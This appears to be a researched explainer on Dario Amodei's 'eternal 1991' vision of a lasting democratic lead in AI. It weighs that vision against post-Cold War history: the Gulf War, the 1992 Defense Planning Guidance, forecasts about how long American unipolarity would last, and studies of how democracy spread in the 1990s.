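# "Eternal 1991": can AI superiority give democracies a lasting version of the post-Cold War order?

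## What did Dario Amodei mean by an "eternal 1991"?

"Eternal 1991" describes a possible future in which democracies gain and keep the upper hand over autocracies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving the United States without a rival of comparable power. Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies, if it got far enough ahead in AI, could bring back a similar situation and make it last.

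### 1991 and the end of history

The year opened with a war over Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. In November 1990 the United Nations Security Council had authorized member states to drive the Iraqi army out by force. The Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, voted in favor, and China abstained. An American-led coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991, and its ground forces attacked in late February and freed Kuwait in about a hundred hours. Roughly 150 Americans died in battle. Few people had expected one of the world's larger armies to be beaten so quickly. President George H. W. Bush had already begun to talk of a "new world order" in which the great powers would act together against aggression.

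In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and tried to take power. The coup failed within three days, and the central government lost most of its authority. Ukrainians voted for independence by more than nine to one on December 1. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and on December 25 Gorbachev resigned. The Soviet Union had not been defeated in war, and the American government had not been pushing for its breakup. As late as August 1, Bush warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism." The post-Cold War order owed a good deal to the Soviet Union's collapse from within.

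The idea that democracy had won, and not only the United States, comes mostly from Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist then on the State Department's policy planning staff. His essay "The End of History?" came out in the summer of 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. Following Hegel, he used "history" to mean the contest between rival ideas of how to organize a society. Fascism had lost that contest in 1945, communism was losing it, and Fukuyama saw no other rival to liberal democracy with universal appeal. He wrote that the world might be reaching "the universalization of Western liberal democracy as the final form of human government." He thought liberal democracy had won in the realm of ideas but not yet fully in the material world, and he expected terrorism, nationalist conflicts and wars to continue.

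Fukuyama's book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) added an explanation of what drives the process. It argued that modern science pushes societies toward similar economies, partly because it makes them richer and partly because it gives them better weapons, so any state that wants to stay independent has to modernize. But he thought that science alone could lead to a prosperous authoritarian state as easily as to a democracy. To explain why societies move toward democracy, he turned to the human desire to have one's dignity recognized by others, which in his view only liberal democracy satisfies for everyone.

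So the year stands for both a distribution of power and a belief about which system had won, and in 1991 the two happened to coincide. Amodei includes both when he describes an eternal 1991 as "a world where democracies have the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams are realized." But either can exist without the other. A coalition of democracies could dominate militarily while autocracy survived across much of the world, and democracy could spread by attraction in a world with no dominant power. Amodei starts with power and hopes that the spread of democracy will follow.

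### The chain of steps

Everything in his argument depends on what he calls "powerful AI." He has in mind a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works on its own for days or weeks, thinks at ten to a hundred times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. His shorthand for it is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," and he thought in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. In a section titled "Peace and governance" he turned to what such a thing would do to world politics. Taken apart into steps, the argument goes like this:

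1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up its own systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make chips.
2. The coalition thereby gains a clear lead in powerful AI. Amodei adds in parentheses that even a temporary lead would count.
3. It turns the lead into "robust military superiority," which he calls the stick.
4. At the same time it offers the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot. He compares it loosely to Atoms for Peace, the program that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries.
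5. As more countries join, the worst adversaries grow isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain as everyone else: they give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a superior foe.
6. The democracies turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage, one that persists after rivals have had time to copy the technology. The "eternal 1991" comes in here.
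7. Inside individual countries, including the autocracies, politics gradually tilts toward democracy.

Amodei gives the most attention to how AI could tilt individual countries toward democracy. Democratic governments with better AI could counter autocracies' propaganda, he writes, and provide information channels and AI services that autocracies can't technically block or monitor. He expects improvements in mental health, well-being and education to help as well, because he thinks all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders. He also argues that repressive governments survive by keeping people from realizing that everyone else sees through the regime too. He imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an uncensorable AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

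By contrast, he says almost nothing about how a temporary lead becomes a durable one. The most obvious way is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so whoever is ahead might pull further ahead. But in a footnote to the same essay, Amodei wrote that although this would probably happen, its effect would be smaller than one might imagine, because things other than intelligence, such as the speed of physical experiments, eventually become the bottleneck. The lead could also last for a political reason. If the adversaries take the bargain, they stop competing, and nobody is trying to catch up. Whether the advantage is "eternal" would then depend heavily on how willing autocrats are to settle.

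It is a little unclear what adversaries would be agreeing to. They must "give up competing with democracies," which does not require a ruler to hold elections. Yet other countries get the benefits in return for backing a strategy to promote democracy, and adversaries are supposed to take the same bargain. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a sympathetic reading, is blunter than Amodei was. It describes a sequence in which Beijing stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan, India and in the South China Sea, receives AI-enhanced goods and services in return, and then has its censorship defeated by AI until Chinese citizens can build a movement for reform. In that version, a ruler who accepts the benefits also accepts something that could remove him from power.

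### What he asserts and what he hopes

Amodei holds firmly that democracies must not be behind when powerful AI arrives, but he presents a lasting order only as a hope. He writes that it "seems very important" for democracies to have the upper hand, because AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate." The coalition is his "current guess" at the best way to get there. If the plan works, democracies *will* lead on the world stage and have the strength to avoid conquest or sabotage. They *may* then be able to make the advantage durable, and this *could*, "optimistically," lead to an eternal 1991. He adds that all of it will be very difficult. Democratic governments and AI companies would have to work closely together, and somebody would have to make "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

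He also opens "Peace and governance" with much of the evidence against his own position. Economic and technological progress tends to lead to democracy and peace, he writes, but the trend is very loose, with frequent and recent backsliding. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them. Fukuyama's final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet." American policymakers believed that free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer, but "that very much didn't happen," and the world now seems headed for a second Cold War. The internet, which once seemed to favor protesters, may favor authoritarian governments instead.

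Amodei's largest concession is that he sees no strong reason to believe AI will inherently favor democracy and peace, in the way he thinks it will favor health and reduce poverty. If anything, he worries about the opposite, because AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are an autocrat's main tools. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely." This is the reason for his plan, since it would matter much less who built AI first if AI favored democracy on its own. Later in the section, he does allow that AI "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere," but only in a world where democracies already control the most powerful systems.

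Near the start of the essay, Amodei suggested that specialists in international relations and several other fields should write a better version together, using his text as a starting prompt. He did not present his own version as expert work in international relations.

Other people have sometimes dropped Amodei's hedges when retelling his idea. Corr summarized the "durable" advantage as a "permanent" one and described the plan as needing a monopoly over the most powerful forms of AI, whereas Amodei had asked for a clear lead. Critics also read the phrase without its hedges. The physicist Max Tegmark replied within the month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he predicted an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. He objects to the plan's first step, which is to scale quickly. Tegmark argues that if the West races, China will race too, both will cut corners on safety, and one of them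 will build AI beyond human control before anybody knows how to control it. On this view, it hardly matters whether a lead would last, because no democracy would hold it.

### Where the word "entente" came from

Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy." The French word means an understanding, and historians use it above all for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Russia was then an autocracy, so the term has no particular historical tie to democracy. In a footnote, he credits the word to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the American military, and says it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same strategy.

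No RAND paper under that title seems to have appeared in the two years since. Tegmark also wrote in October 2024 that RAND used the term "entente", but he named no paper. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which did come out, uses the word in a quite different sense. It draws lessons from a scenario exercise about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser name for roughly what Amodei means by powerful AI. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter Chinese progress, while those who worried most about safety were readier to give up absolute advantage over China to reach an entente. That entente is an accommodation in which the United States would give up part of its lead, whereas Amodei's is meant to gain a lead. Unless the paper came out under another name, the reasoning behind the strategy has to come from Amodei's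 own writing, which in 2024 amounted to a few paragraphs.

### The end state in his later writing

Three months later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei explained how a temporary lead might become lasting. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model, which led some commentators to conclude that American export controls on AI chips were pointless. Amodei argued the opposite. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides, and he doubted that even parity would stay balanced, since China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China could not get them, the world would be unipolar "at least temporarily," with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. He said it was unclear whether that would last. But because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI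 systems, it was at least possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," which is nearly the wording of the 2024 essay. He also kept that essay's offer to share the benefits of AI. A footnote says that everyone, including China, should get the benefits in science and medicine, and that the aim is to prevent military dominance by authoritarian states.

In February 2025, Amodei described a much less lasting advantage to the journalist Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. The largest American lead he could imagine was about two years. In the long run, he said, the world would need "some kind of international governance of the technology, some kind of stable equilibrium," and he hoped the United States would lead in setting it up and negotiate from strength. He said the plan was not just to crush America's adversaries, which he did not think would even work. In this version,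 a democratic lead is still valuable because democracies can use it to negotiate better terms before it runs out, which is in some ways more plausible than an advantage that never ends.

Amodei's tone hardened again in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that a coalition of democracies with "predominance" in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and also contain them and limit their use of AI for repression. He presented self-improving AI as a danger, a "runaway advantage" that an authoritarian country must not be the first to reach. He also described a stronger position one could take, that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. In May, Anthropic said in a company paper that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. *Policy on the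 AI Exponential*, published in June, gave the fullest account yet of the coalition. Its members would share chips, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Countries "less naturally aligned" with the founding democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which seems to leave room for governments that are not democratic. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the democracies would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside. The essay does not mention Fukuyama or use the phrase "eternal 1991".

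By the autumn Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. In the last step of his plan, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, paying attention to whether compliance can be verified. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he asked the United States to seek coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. He also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

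That last proposal is hard to reconcile with the eternal 1991. In January 2025, Amodei named only one way a temporary lead might become durable, which was AI that builds better AI. By November 2026, he wanted the law to restrain it. He still wants to preserve the lead, and he maintained in September that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. But a democratic coalition that obeys such a limit keeps its advantage mainly by holding other countries back through chip controls or by reaching an agreement with them, and both have to be actively maintained.

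### Which links the past can test

Several steps in the chain have precedents. For four decades, Western governments used a committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. After 1991 the United States had the kind of military superiority that Amodei's coalition would seek, so there is a record of how long such superiority lasts and whether weaker powers accept it or arm against it. There is also a record of what happened inside other countries while democracies were dominant, and of how autocratic governments responded when richer states offered them trade, aid or membership in return for reform.

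The 1990s offer little evidence about other links in the argument. No country has yet had AI that could design its own successors without people, so nobody knows whether that would let a leader pull ahead permanently or only for a year or two. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't show whether a lead in AI could give a country superiority over a nuclear-armed state. Whether democracies could get information past an autocracy's censors, and whether they could keep control of the AI systems doing all this work, will also depend on the technology.

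The bargain with the adversaries has only partial precedent. Rulers have turned down offers from stronger democracies before, and their reasons are documented, but none of those offers included cures for most of the diseases likely to kill them and their people.

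## How dominant was the United States after 1991, and how long was that expected to last?

After 1991 the United States had armed forces that no other country could match, and most of the world's rich countries were on its side. Political scientists call this unipolarity, meaning that one state is far stronger than any other. Some expected it to last about a decade, others several decades.

### The size of the lead

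The shares below are rounded percentages of the world total. The output shares are approximate and follow World Bank and International Monetary Fund series. The 2025 military spending shares come from *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the standard source for military spending. The earlier military shares are rougher.

| Measure | Country | About 1991 | 2000 | 2025 |
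|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | United States | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| | China | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| | Russia | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Output at purchasing power parity | United States | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| | China | 4 | 7 | 19–20 |
| | Russia | 4–5 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Military spending | United States | about 40 | about 40 | 33 |
| | China | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| | Russia | unclear | 1 | 7 |

At market exchange rates, the American share of world output was the same in 2025 as in 1991, while China's share rose from 2 percent to 17. So the United States has declined since 1991 only in the sense that another country caught up.

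Market exchange rates swing for reasons that have little to do with a country's strength. Russia's economy shrank badly in the 1990s, but its share in 2000 exaggerates the decline because the rouble had collapsed in 1998. Market rates also undervalue whatever a government buys at home in its own currency, including soldiers and most of the labor that goes into weapons. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by pricing the same goods and services equally everywhere, and on that measure China overtook the United States in the mid-2010s. But a country can't buy imported machinery or chips at domestic prices. The conversion also rests on price surveys, which can be badly off. In 2007 the World Bank cut its estimate of China's economy by about 40 percent after a better survey. And a poor country with a billion people has to use much of its output to feed and house them, so total output on either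 measure overstates what its government can spend on power.

Military spending is closer to what we want to know, though it covers only one year's purchases and leaves out the ships, aircraft and trained crews a country already has. In 2000 the American armed forces still relied partly on equipment bought in the 1980s. SIPRI put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, China's at an estimated $336 billion and Russia's at an estimated $190 billion. Those dollar figures understate what China and Russia get for their money, for the reason just given, and neither government is open about its budget. The United States also spreads its forces over several continents, while China can concentrate most of its own near Taiwan. There is no usable Soviet figure for 1991, so the military entries in the 1991 column are for 1992, when the rouble was falling so fast that a Russian share would mean very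 little.

None of these numbers reflects alliances, which may have mattered more than anything else in 1991. Japan then produced about 15 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates and Germany about 8 percent. They had the most obvious means to become rivals of the United States, but both relied on it for their defense.

### How the Gulf War made the gap visible

Iraq had thousands of tanks in and around Kuwait, a dense system of air defenses and an army that had just fought Iran for eight years. Some American forecasts before the Gulf War predicted thousands of dead, but the whole coalition lost roughly 240 people in battle. It flew more than 100,000 sorties and lost about 40 aircraft to enemy action. American intelligence first guessed that 100,000 Iraqi soldiers had died. Later estimates were far lower, many around 20,000 or less, but Iraq still lost most of its tanks in the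 area.

On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, F-117 stealth aircraft, which radar could hardly detect, bombed command posts and communications in Baghdad while cruise missiles hit other targets. Once Iraq's air defense network had broken down, ordinary aircraft could attack without hurrying from above the range of most Iraqi guns. They dropped laser-guided bombs on bridges and aircraft shelters and later, at night, on individual tanks dug into the sand. The satellite-based Global Positioning System was still incomplete, but it let armored divisions find their way across the empty desert west of Kuwait and attack the Iraqi army from the side, when it had mostly prepared for an attack from the south.

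The war was less high-tech than it looked on television. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs were guided. Congress's auditors later found that the Air Force and the manufacturers had overstated how well the new weapons worked, and there is no confirmed case of aircrews destroying one of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that technology alone can't explain such lopsided losses, because some American units with older equipment also won easily. In his account, Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries far enough forward, and the new weapons let well-trained opponents punish those mistakes severely. I find this persuasive as an explanation of the ground war, and it matters for how long a military lead lasts.

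 A rival can buy or copy a guided bomb much faster than it can retrain an army.

Charles Krauthammer, an American newspaper columnist, drew his conclusions in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990) before the Gulf War bombing started. He pointed out that Germany and Japan, supposedly the coming great powers, had "generally hidden under the table" during the crisis, and he took this as proof that wealth alone doesn't make a country a great power. He also described American secretaries of state and treasury going around the world "rattling tin cups" to pay for the deployment. The United States could win the war almost by itself but preferred to have help paying for it, and allies ended up covering about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost.

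The Chinese army studied the war closely and began to modernize in response. European governments resolved to fix the weaknesses the war had exposed in their own forces, but Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that their resolve "produced few results."

### The plan to prevent a new rival

A year after the war, Pentagon officials wrote the closest thing there has been to an official plan for making the American dominance of 1991 permanent. It was the 1992 draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets out what the armed services should prepare for when they draw up their budgets. Zalmay Khalilzad wrote most of the draft in the policy office, which Paul Wolfowitz ran under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

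MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) reprints parts of the draft of February 18. The draft's first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as threatening as the Soviet Union had been, on former Soviet territory or anywhere else. This required the United States to keep any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to support a global power. The draft listed Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia as such regions.

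The drafters also wanted to keep friendly countries from becoming rivals. The United States was to take enough account of the advanced industrial countries' interests that they would not want to challenge its leadership. It was also to keep the means to deter potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role," according to a passage quoted in *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*, a profile on Militarist Monitor, a website critical of American military policy. Amodei's plan also combines a carrot and a stick, but the drafters meant both partly for America's own allies.

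Long excerpts of the leaked draft appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in early March. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) reported that the planners had decisively rejected calls to share power with other countries, and wanted to be able to expand American forces again if a "global competitor" appeared. In the draft, the Pentagon also sought to discourage countries like Japan and Germany, which had just helped pay for the Gulf War, from growing too ambitious. Foreign governments and members of Congress complained, and Senator Joe Biden mocked the idea as a "Pax Americana." The administration played the document down as an early draft that Cheney had not approved, but in private he seems to have liked it. According to Militarist Monitor, he told Khalilzad, "You've discovered a new rationale for our role in the world."

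Wolfowitz's deputy, Lewis Libby, oversaw a rewrite that dropped the language about blocking new rivals and put more weight on alliances. Cheney published an unclassified version in January 1993, days before he left office. Its aim was still to keep hostile powers from controlling critical regions, but it now described those powers as undemocratic. This was much closer to Amodei's coalition, in which other democracies are partners and only autocracies need containing.

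The rewrite may not have changed American policy much. The political scientist Christopher Layne wrote in 2006 that the Clinton administration toned down the talk of unipolarity but kept the strategy, and that George W. Bush's government said openly in 2002 that no other state should hope to equal American power. The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), likewise treats the leaked draft as a blueprint for extending American supremacy within an open, democratic order. Neither the draft nor the rewrite forecast how long that supremacy would last. The guidance covered six budget years and assumed that the United States would have to keep working to stay ahead.

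### The forecasts

Krauthammer thought unipolarity would last a few decades, until other great powers equaled the United States in "perhaps another generation or so." He argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to join. Many people, following the historian Paul Kennedy, thought the country would exhaust itself through "imperial overstretch," meaning commitments abroad that it could not afford. Krauthammer replied that it was spending 5.4 percent of its national product on defense, little more than half the share it had spent under President John F. Kennedy. He thought the danger lay at home, in low savings, poor schools, public debt and a revival of isolationism. If Americans ruined their economy, he gave the unipolar moment perhaps one decade; otherwise it might last three or four. In *The Lonely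 Superpower*, published in The New Republic after the Gulf War, he still wrote that a world of several great powers was "decades away."

His prediction would have been wrong if another country had equaled the United States by about 2010 without an American economic collapse. It would also be wrong if the United States still had no equal well after 2030, since he called American dominance a moment and expected it to end.

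In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Layne predicted a much earlier end to American dominance, with the world having several great powers again sometime between 2000 and 2010. He gave two main reasons. Economies grow at different rates, so a leader's share of world power eventually shrinks. And states have no world government to protect them, so they arm or form alliances against a power that might threaten them. He found that new great powers had risen during two earlier periods of dominance, France's under Louis XIV and Britain's in the middle of the nineteenth century. He thought American policy could not stop new powers from rising, and that trying to would make other countries more anxious to catch up.

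Layne's prediction is easy to check because he gave dates. For it to be right, at least one new great power had to emerge by 2010. His explanation also required that fear of American power be part of what drove that country's rise. A country that only grew rich would support his argument about growth but provide little evidence about balancing.

Waltz was the leading figure in structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he did not accept that the world had become unipolar. He argued that a weakened form of the two-power world survived, because Russia could still look after itself and no new great power had yet appeared. He expected up to three new great powers within ten to twenty years, between 2003 and 2013: Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China. To count as a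 great power, a state needed a combination of population and territory, resources, economic capacity, military strength, political stability and competence.

By 2000 Waltz agreed that the world was unipolar, but he called this the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant power takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states can't be sure that it always will, so they have reason to build up their own strength. This weakens the hope that good behavior will make a democratic lead acceptable, because in his account weaker states fear the power itself. Waltz thought that balancing against the United States was slow because there were few states able to do it. Earlier great wars had left several great powers standing, but the Cold War left only one.

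This time Waltz gave no date, and said that theory couldn't supply one. He thought the emergence of a new balance seemed slow to people living through it but would look like "the blink of an eye" in historical terms. Without a date, the general forecast is nearly impossible to refute, because a believer can always wait longer. Some of his more specific claims are easier to judge. He thought the shift was happening in Asia, that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competent, and that Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons would not last indefinitely.

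William Wohlforth, then at Georgetown University, made the main case for a long unipolar era in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Other states can balance against a leader that is only somewhat stronger than they are. Beyond a certain threshold, he thought, matching the leader costs so much that they stop trying, and the United States had passed that threshold. The United States also has oceans on two sides and no strong neighbors, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany are all near other powerful states. If one of them armed heavily enough to worry Washington, it would alarm its neighbors first, and they would probably turn to the United States for help.

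Wohlforth thought unipolarity might last as long as the Cold War's two-power order had, which would take it into the 2030s. He saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the chief danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he and Stephen Brooks returned to the argument in *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002). They noted that Russia had declined further and Japan had stagnated, so two of the supposed challengers looked weaker than in 1991.

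Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, which disputes the claim that unipolarity was peaceful, quotes Wohlforth as expecting no state to be able to take on the United States "for many decades." Wohlforth meant this to hold for each underlying element of power, so a country that drew level in economic output alone would count against his prediction, even if its navy stayed far behind. His argument about the threshold would fail if a country decided that a military challenge was worthwhile while the gap was still large.

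Krauthammer was predicting the rise of an equal to the United States, whereas Layne and Waltz were predicting only another great power, which could be much weaker. A China strong enough to contest American control of the western Pacific, but not to fight wars on the other side of the world, would meet Waltz's definition of a great power without ending Krauthammer's "unipolar moment". The lower standard may be the relevant one for Amodei's purposes, because a rival doesn't have to be America's equal to refuse a democratic coalition's terms.

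## Did American dominance spread democracy in the 1990s?

American dominance helped, but democracy had already been spreading since the mid-1970s, and the biggest single boost came in 1989, when the Soviet government stopped supporting communist rulers in Eastern Europe. After that, Western governments had more money and influence than any rival, and in some countries they used both to press for elections. Amodei hopes that a democratic lead in AI would gradually move politics inside other countries toward democracy, and the 1990s are the best evidence on whether a lead has that effect.

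### How many democracies there were

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, asks experts to rate how countries are governed. The website Our World in Data uses these ratings to sort countries into types. In an electoral democracy, citizens can take part in meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections. In a liberal democracy, minorities also have rights of their own, and courts and the legislature constrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multi-party elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them meaningful.

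By V-Dem's ratings, the world had a little over 40 electoral and liberal democracies in 1985, more than 60 in 1991 and about 85 in 2000. About half of the rise therefore came before the Soviet Union dissolved. These figures are approximate because V-Dem revises its past ratings every year. Freedom House, an American organization with a looser standard, counted 69 electoral democracies in 1989 and 120 in 2000.

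The break around 1990 looks sharper in percentages. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), Carles Boix, a political scientist then at Princeton, found that democracies made up between 30 and 40 percent of sovereign countries from 1960 to 1990, and almost two-thirds by the end of the century. The share dipped as dozens of colonies became independent in the 1960s and early 1970s and most of them soon had autocratic governments, but it recovered before 1990.

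The "third wave" of democratization, as the American political scientist Samuel Huntington called it, was well under way while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, rank the term among the most widely recognized metaphors in recent social science. The wave began in 1974, when Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. The Greek junta fell the same year, and Spain held free elections in 1977. In Latin America, soldiers gave up power in Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil between 1979 and 1985. Filipinos drove out Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, and South Korea's rulers conceded a direct presidential election in 1987.

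The United States helped bring about some of these changes. Boix gives the example of South Korea. During a crisis there in 1979–80, the American government preferred to keep the dictatorship because it feared another Iranian revolution. In 1987, when South Korea was much richer, the American government strongly supported the move to democracy. So American support also mattered before 1991, and the United States could give it without dominating the world.

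### What a sudden change in power does

The best-known theory of why democracy spreads in bursts is that of Seva Gunitsky of the University of Toronto, who argued in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that abrupt shifts in power among the leading states, or "hegemonic shocks," set off waves of reform in other countries. A state that suddenly rises can impose its form of government by force (coercion) or reward countries that adopt it (inducement). Other countries may also copy it with little effort on its part, because its success makes its system look like the one that works (emulation). Fascism and communism spread in the same ways when Germany and the Soviet Union were rising.

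*Seva Gunitsky's "Aftershocks"* (2017), a short piece about his book, compares what followed 1918, 1945 and the Soviet collapse. After the First World War, democracy spread mainly through emulation. Almost all the new states in Europe adopted democratic institutions such as parliaments and universal suffrage, though the United States was largely unwilling to promote them. This democratic wave then failed, and Gunitsky notes that the Soviet Union and Germany, both excluded from the negotiations at Versailles, later offered rival visions of the modern state.

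Coercion and inducement mattered much more after 1945. The Allies occupied western Germany and Japan and rebuilt their governments, and American aid under the Marshall Plan rewarded Western European countries for staying out of the communist camp. The Soviet Union, also a victor, imposed communism on Eastern Europe. Gunitsky argues that coercion plays such a large part in the waves that follow a great war because the war temporarily makes occupations easier and more legitimate.

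In 1991 there had been no such war. The United States faced few constraints, but it also faced few threats, which Gunitsky thinks weakened its interest in rebuilding other countries' institutions. The new wave spread mostly without American soldiers, and in Eastern Europe it began when Soviet coercion ended. His *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014) uses the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying each other. In 1989 the shared cause was the Soviet decision to stop defending communist governments. Protesters then also learned from their neighbors' success, but dissidents had been pushing for reform for years and could do little until Soviet policy changed.

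Gunitsky expects every democratic wave to roll back at least partly, because the shock that starts it also pushes democracy into countries that can't sustain it. He calls this "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. Once the excitement fades, outside pressure weakens or changes direction, and the broad coalition that brought down the old ruler breaks up because its members agreed on little else. Surviving autocrats learn how to avoid the same fate, and people who watched a revolution succeed abroad turn out to have misjudged their own country's chances. The rollback after 1918 was nearly total, while the one in Africa after the Soviet collapse was partial but persistent. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had no comparable rollback for four decades, but only because Soviet force held them in place.

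To test the theory, Gunitsky compared countries' democracy scores from 1900 to 2000 with changes in the American share of the great powers' combined strength. His main measure of strength was an index of population, industry and military resources. When the American share rose, other countries tended to become more democratic, even after accounting for their income, their past governments and how democratic their neighbors were. In *Robustness Checks*, a supplement to the article, the result also held in five of six tests that measured power by economic output. The tests use about 7,000 observations, one for each country in each year, but American power has only one value a year and jumped only a few times in the century, so the result depends on a handful of events.

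The Soviet collapse also fits Gunitsky's theory worst. Kyle Lascurettes, a political scientist who reviewed Gunitsky's book for Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), found that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s on the power index Gunitsky used. The Soviet score slipped only slightly until 1988 and fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen. Lascurettes suggested that their fall partly caused the loss of Soviet power, whereas in Gunitsky's theory the loss of power comes first. Gunitsky replied that he could accept that Soviet domestic reforms caused the shock, because its effects on other countries were much the same whatever the cause.

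That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to repeat 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to save communism by modernizing it. No Western government could have made him loosen his grip on Eastern Europe as he did, and a coalition with superior AI could not count on an adversary doing the same.

Gunitsky's theory also implies that even an *eternal* 1991 might produce only one wave of democratization. In his account, a change in power sets off a wave. If he is right, the pressure for reform fades once a lead has settled, because there is no new shock, even though the leader is as strong as before.

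### Whether the dominant powers have to be democracies

Boix's work is more encouraging on this point because, in his account, it matters which powers are dominant, not only which have just become dominant. He tested the disputed claim that countries become democratic as they grow richer. Using data on sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000, he compared each country with its own past and controlled for anything that affected the whole world in a given year. Over the full period, countries did tend to become more democratic as their incomes rose. But the effect was strong in some periods and absent in others, and Boix thought the great powers were part of the reason.

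He grouped the years by which great powers existed and how they chose their allies. The last column below gives his estimate of how strongly income affected democracy in each period. A higher number means growth did more for democracy.

| International order | Years | Effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies dominate | 1800–1848 | −0.03 |
| Alliances ignore the form of government | 1849–1917 | 0.08 |
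| Democracies and autocracies in rival camps | 1933–1990 | 0.10 |
| All great powers are democracies | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.17 |

Boix calculated how much more democratic a country would become if its income per person rose from $1,000 to $12,000. On a scale from 0 (no democracy) to 1 (full democracy), it would gain about 0.5 when democracies dominated and only about 0.15 in the two middle kinds of order.

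A democratic great power's willingness to support democracy abroad depends on what it fears might follow. During the Cold War, Washington worried that a free election in a poor, divided country might end in a revolution and a new Soviet ally, so it often preferred a friendly dictator. After 1991 no rival was in a position to take advantage of such a revolution, and backing democracy became much less risky. Boix's figures on alliances fit this explanation. American allies were generally less likely than other countries to lose their democracy, but during the Cold War this advantage disappeared and probably reversed. The Middle East was an exception after 1991. The United States kept supporting most of the region's autocrats because it considered the liberal opposition too weak and feared who else might replace those autocrats.

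The size of the effect is uncertain. All the great powers were democracies for only about 25 years in total, in two periods, and the earlier one ended with Hitler in power. When Boix also controlled for the number of democracies on each country's continent, the estimated effect of the international order on new democracies shrank by about a third. In a separate test, he found that income had a strong effect over the period from 1976 to 2000. Most of those years came before the Soviet collapse, so American dominance can't explain all of the change.

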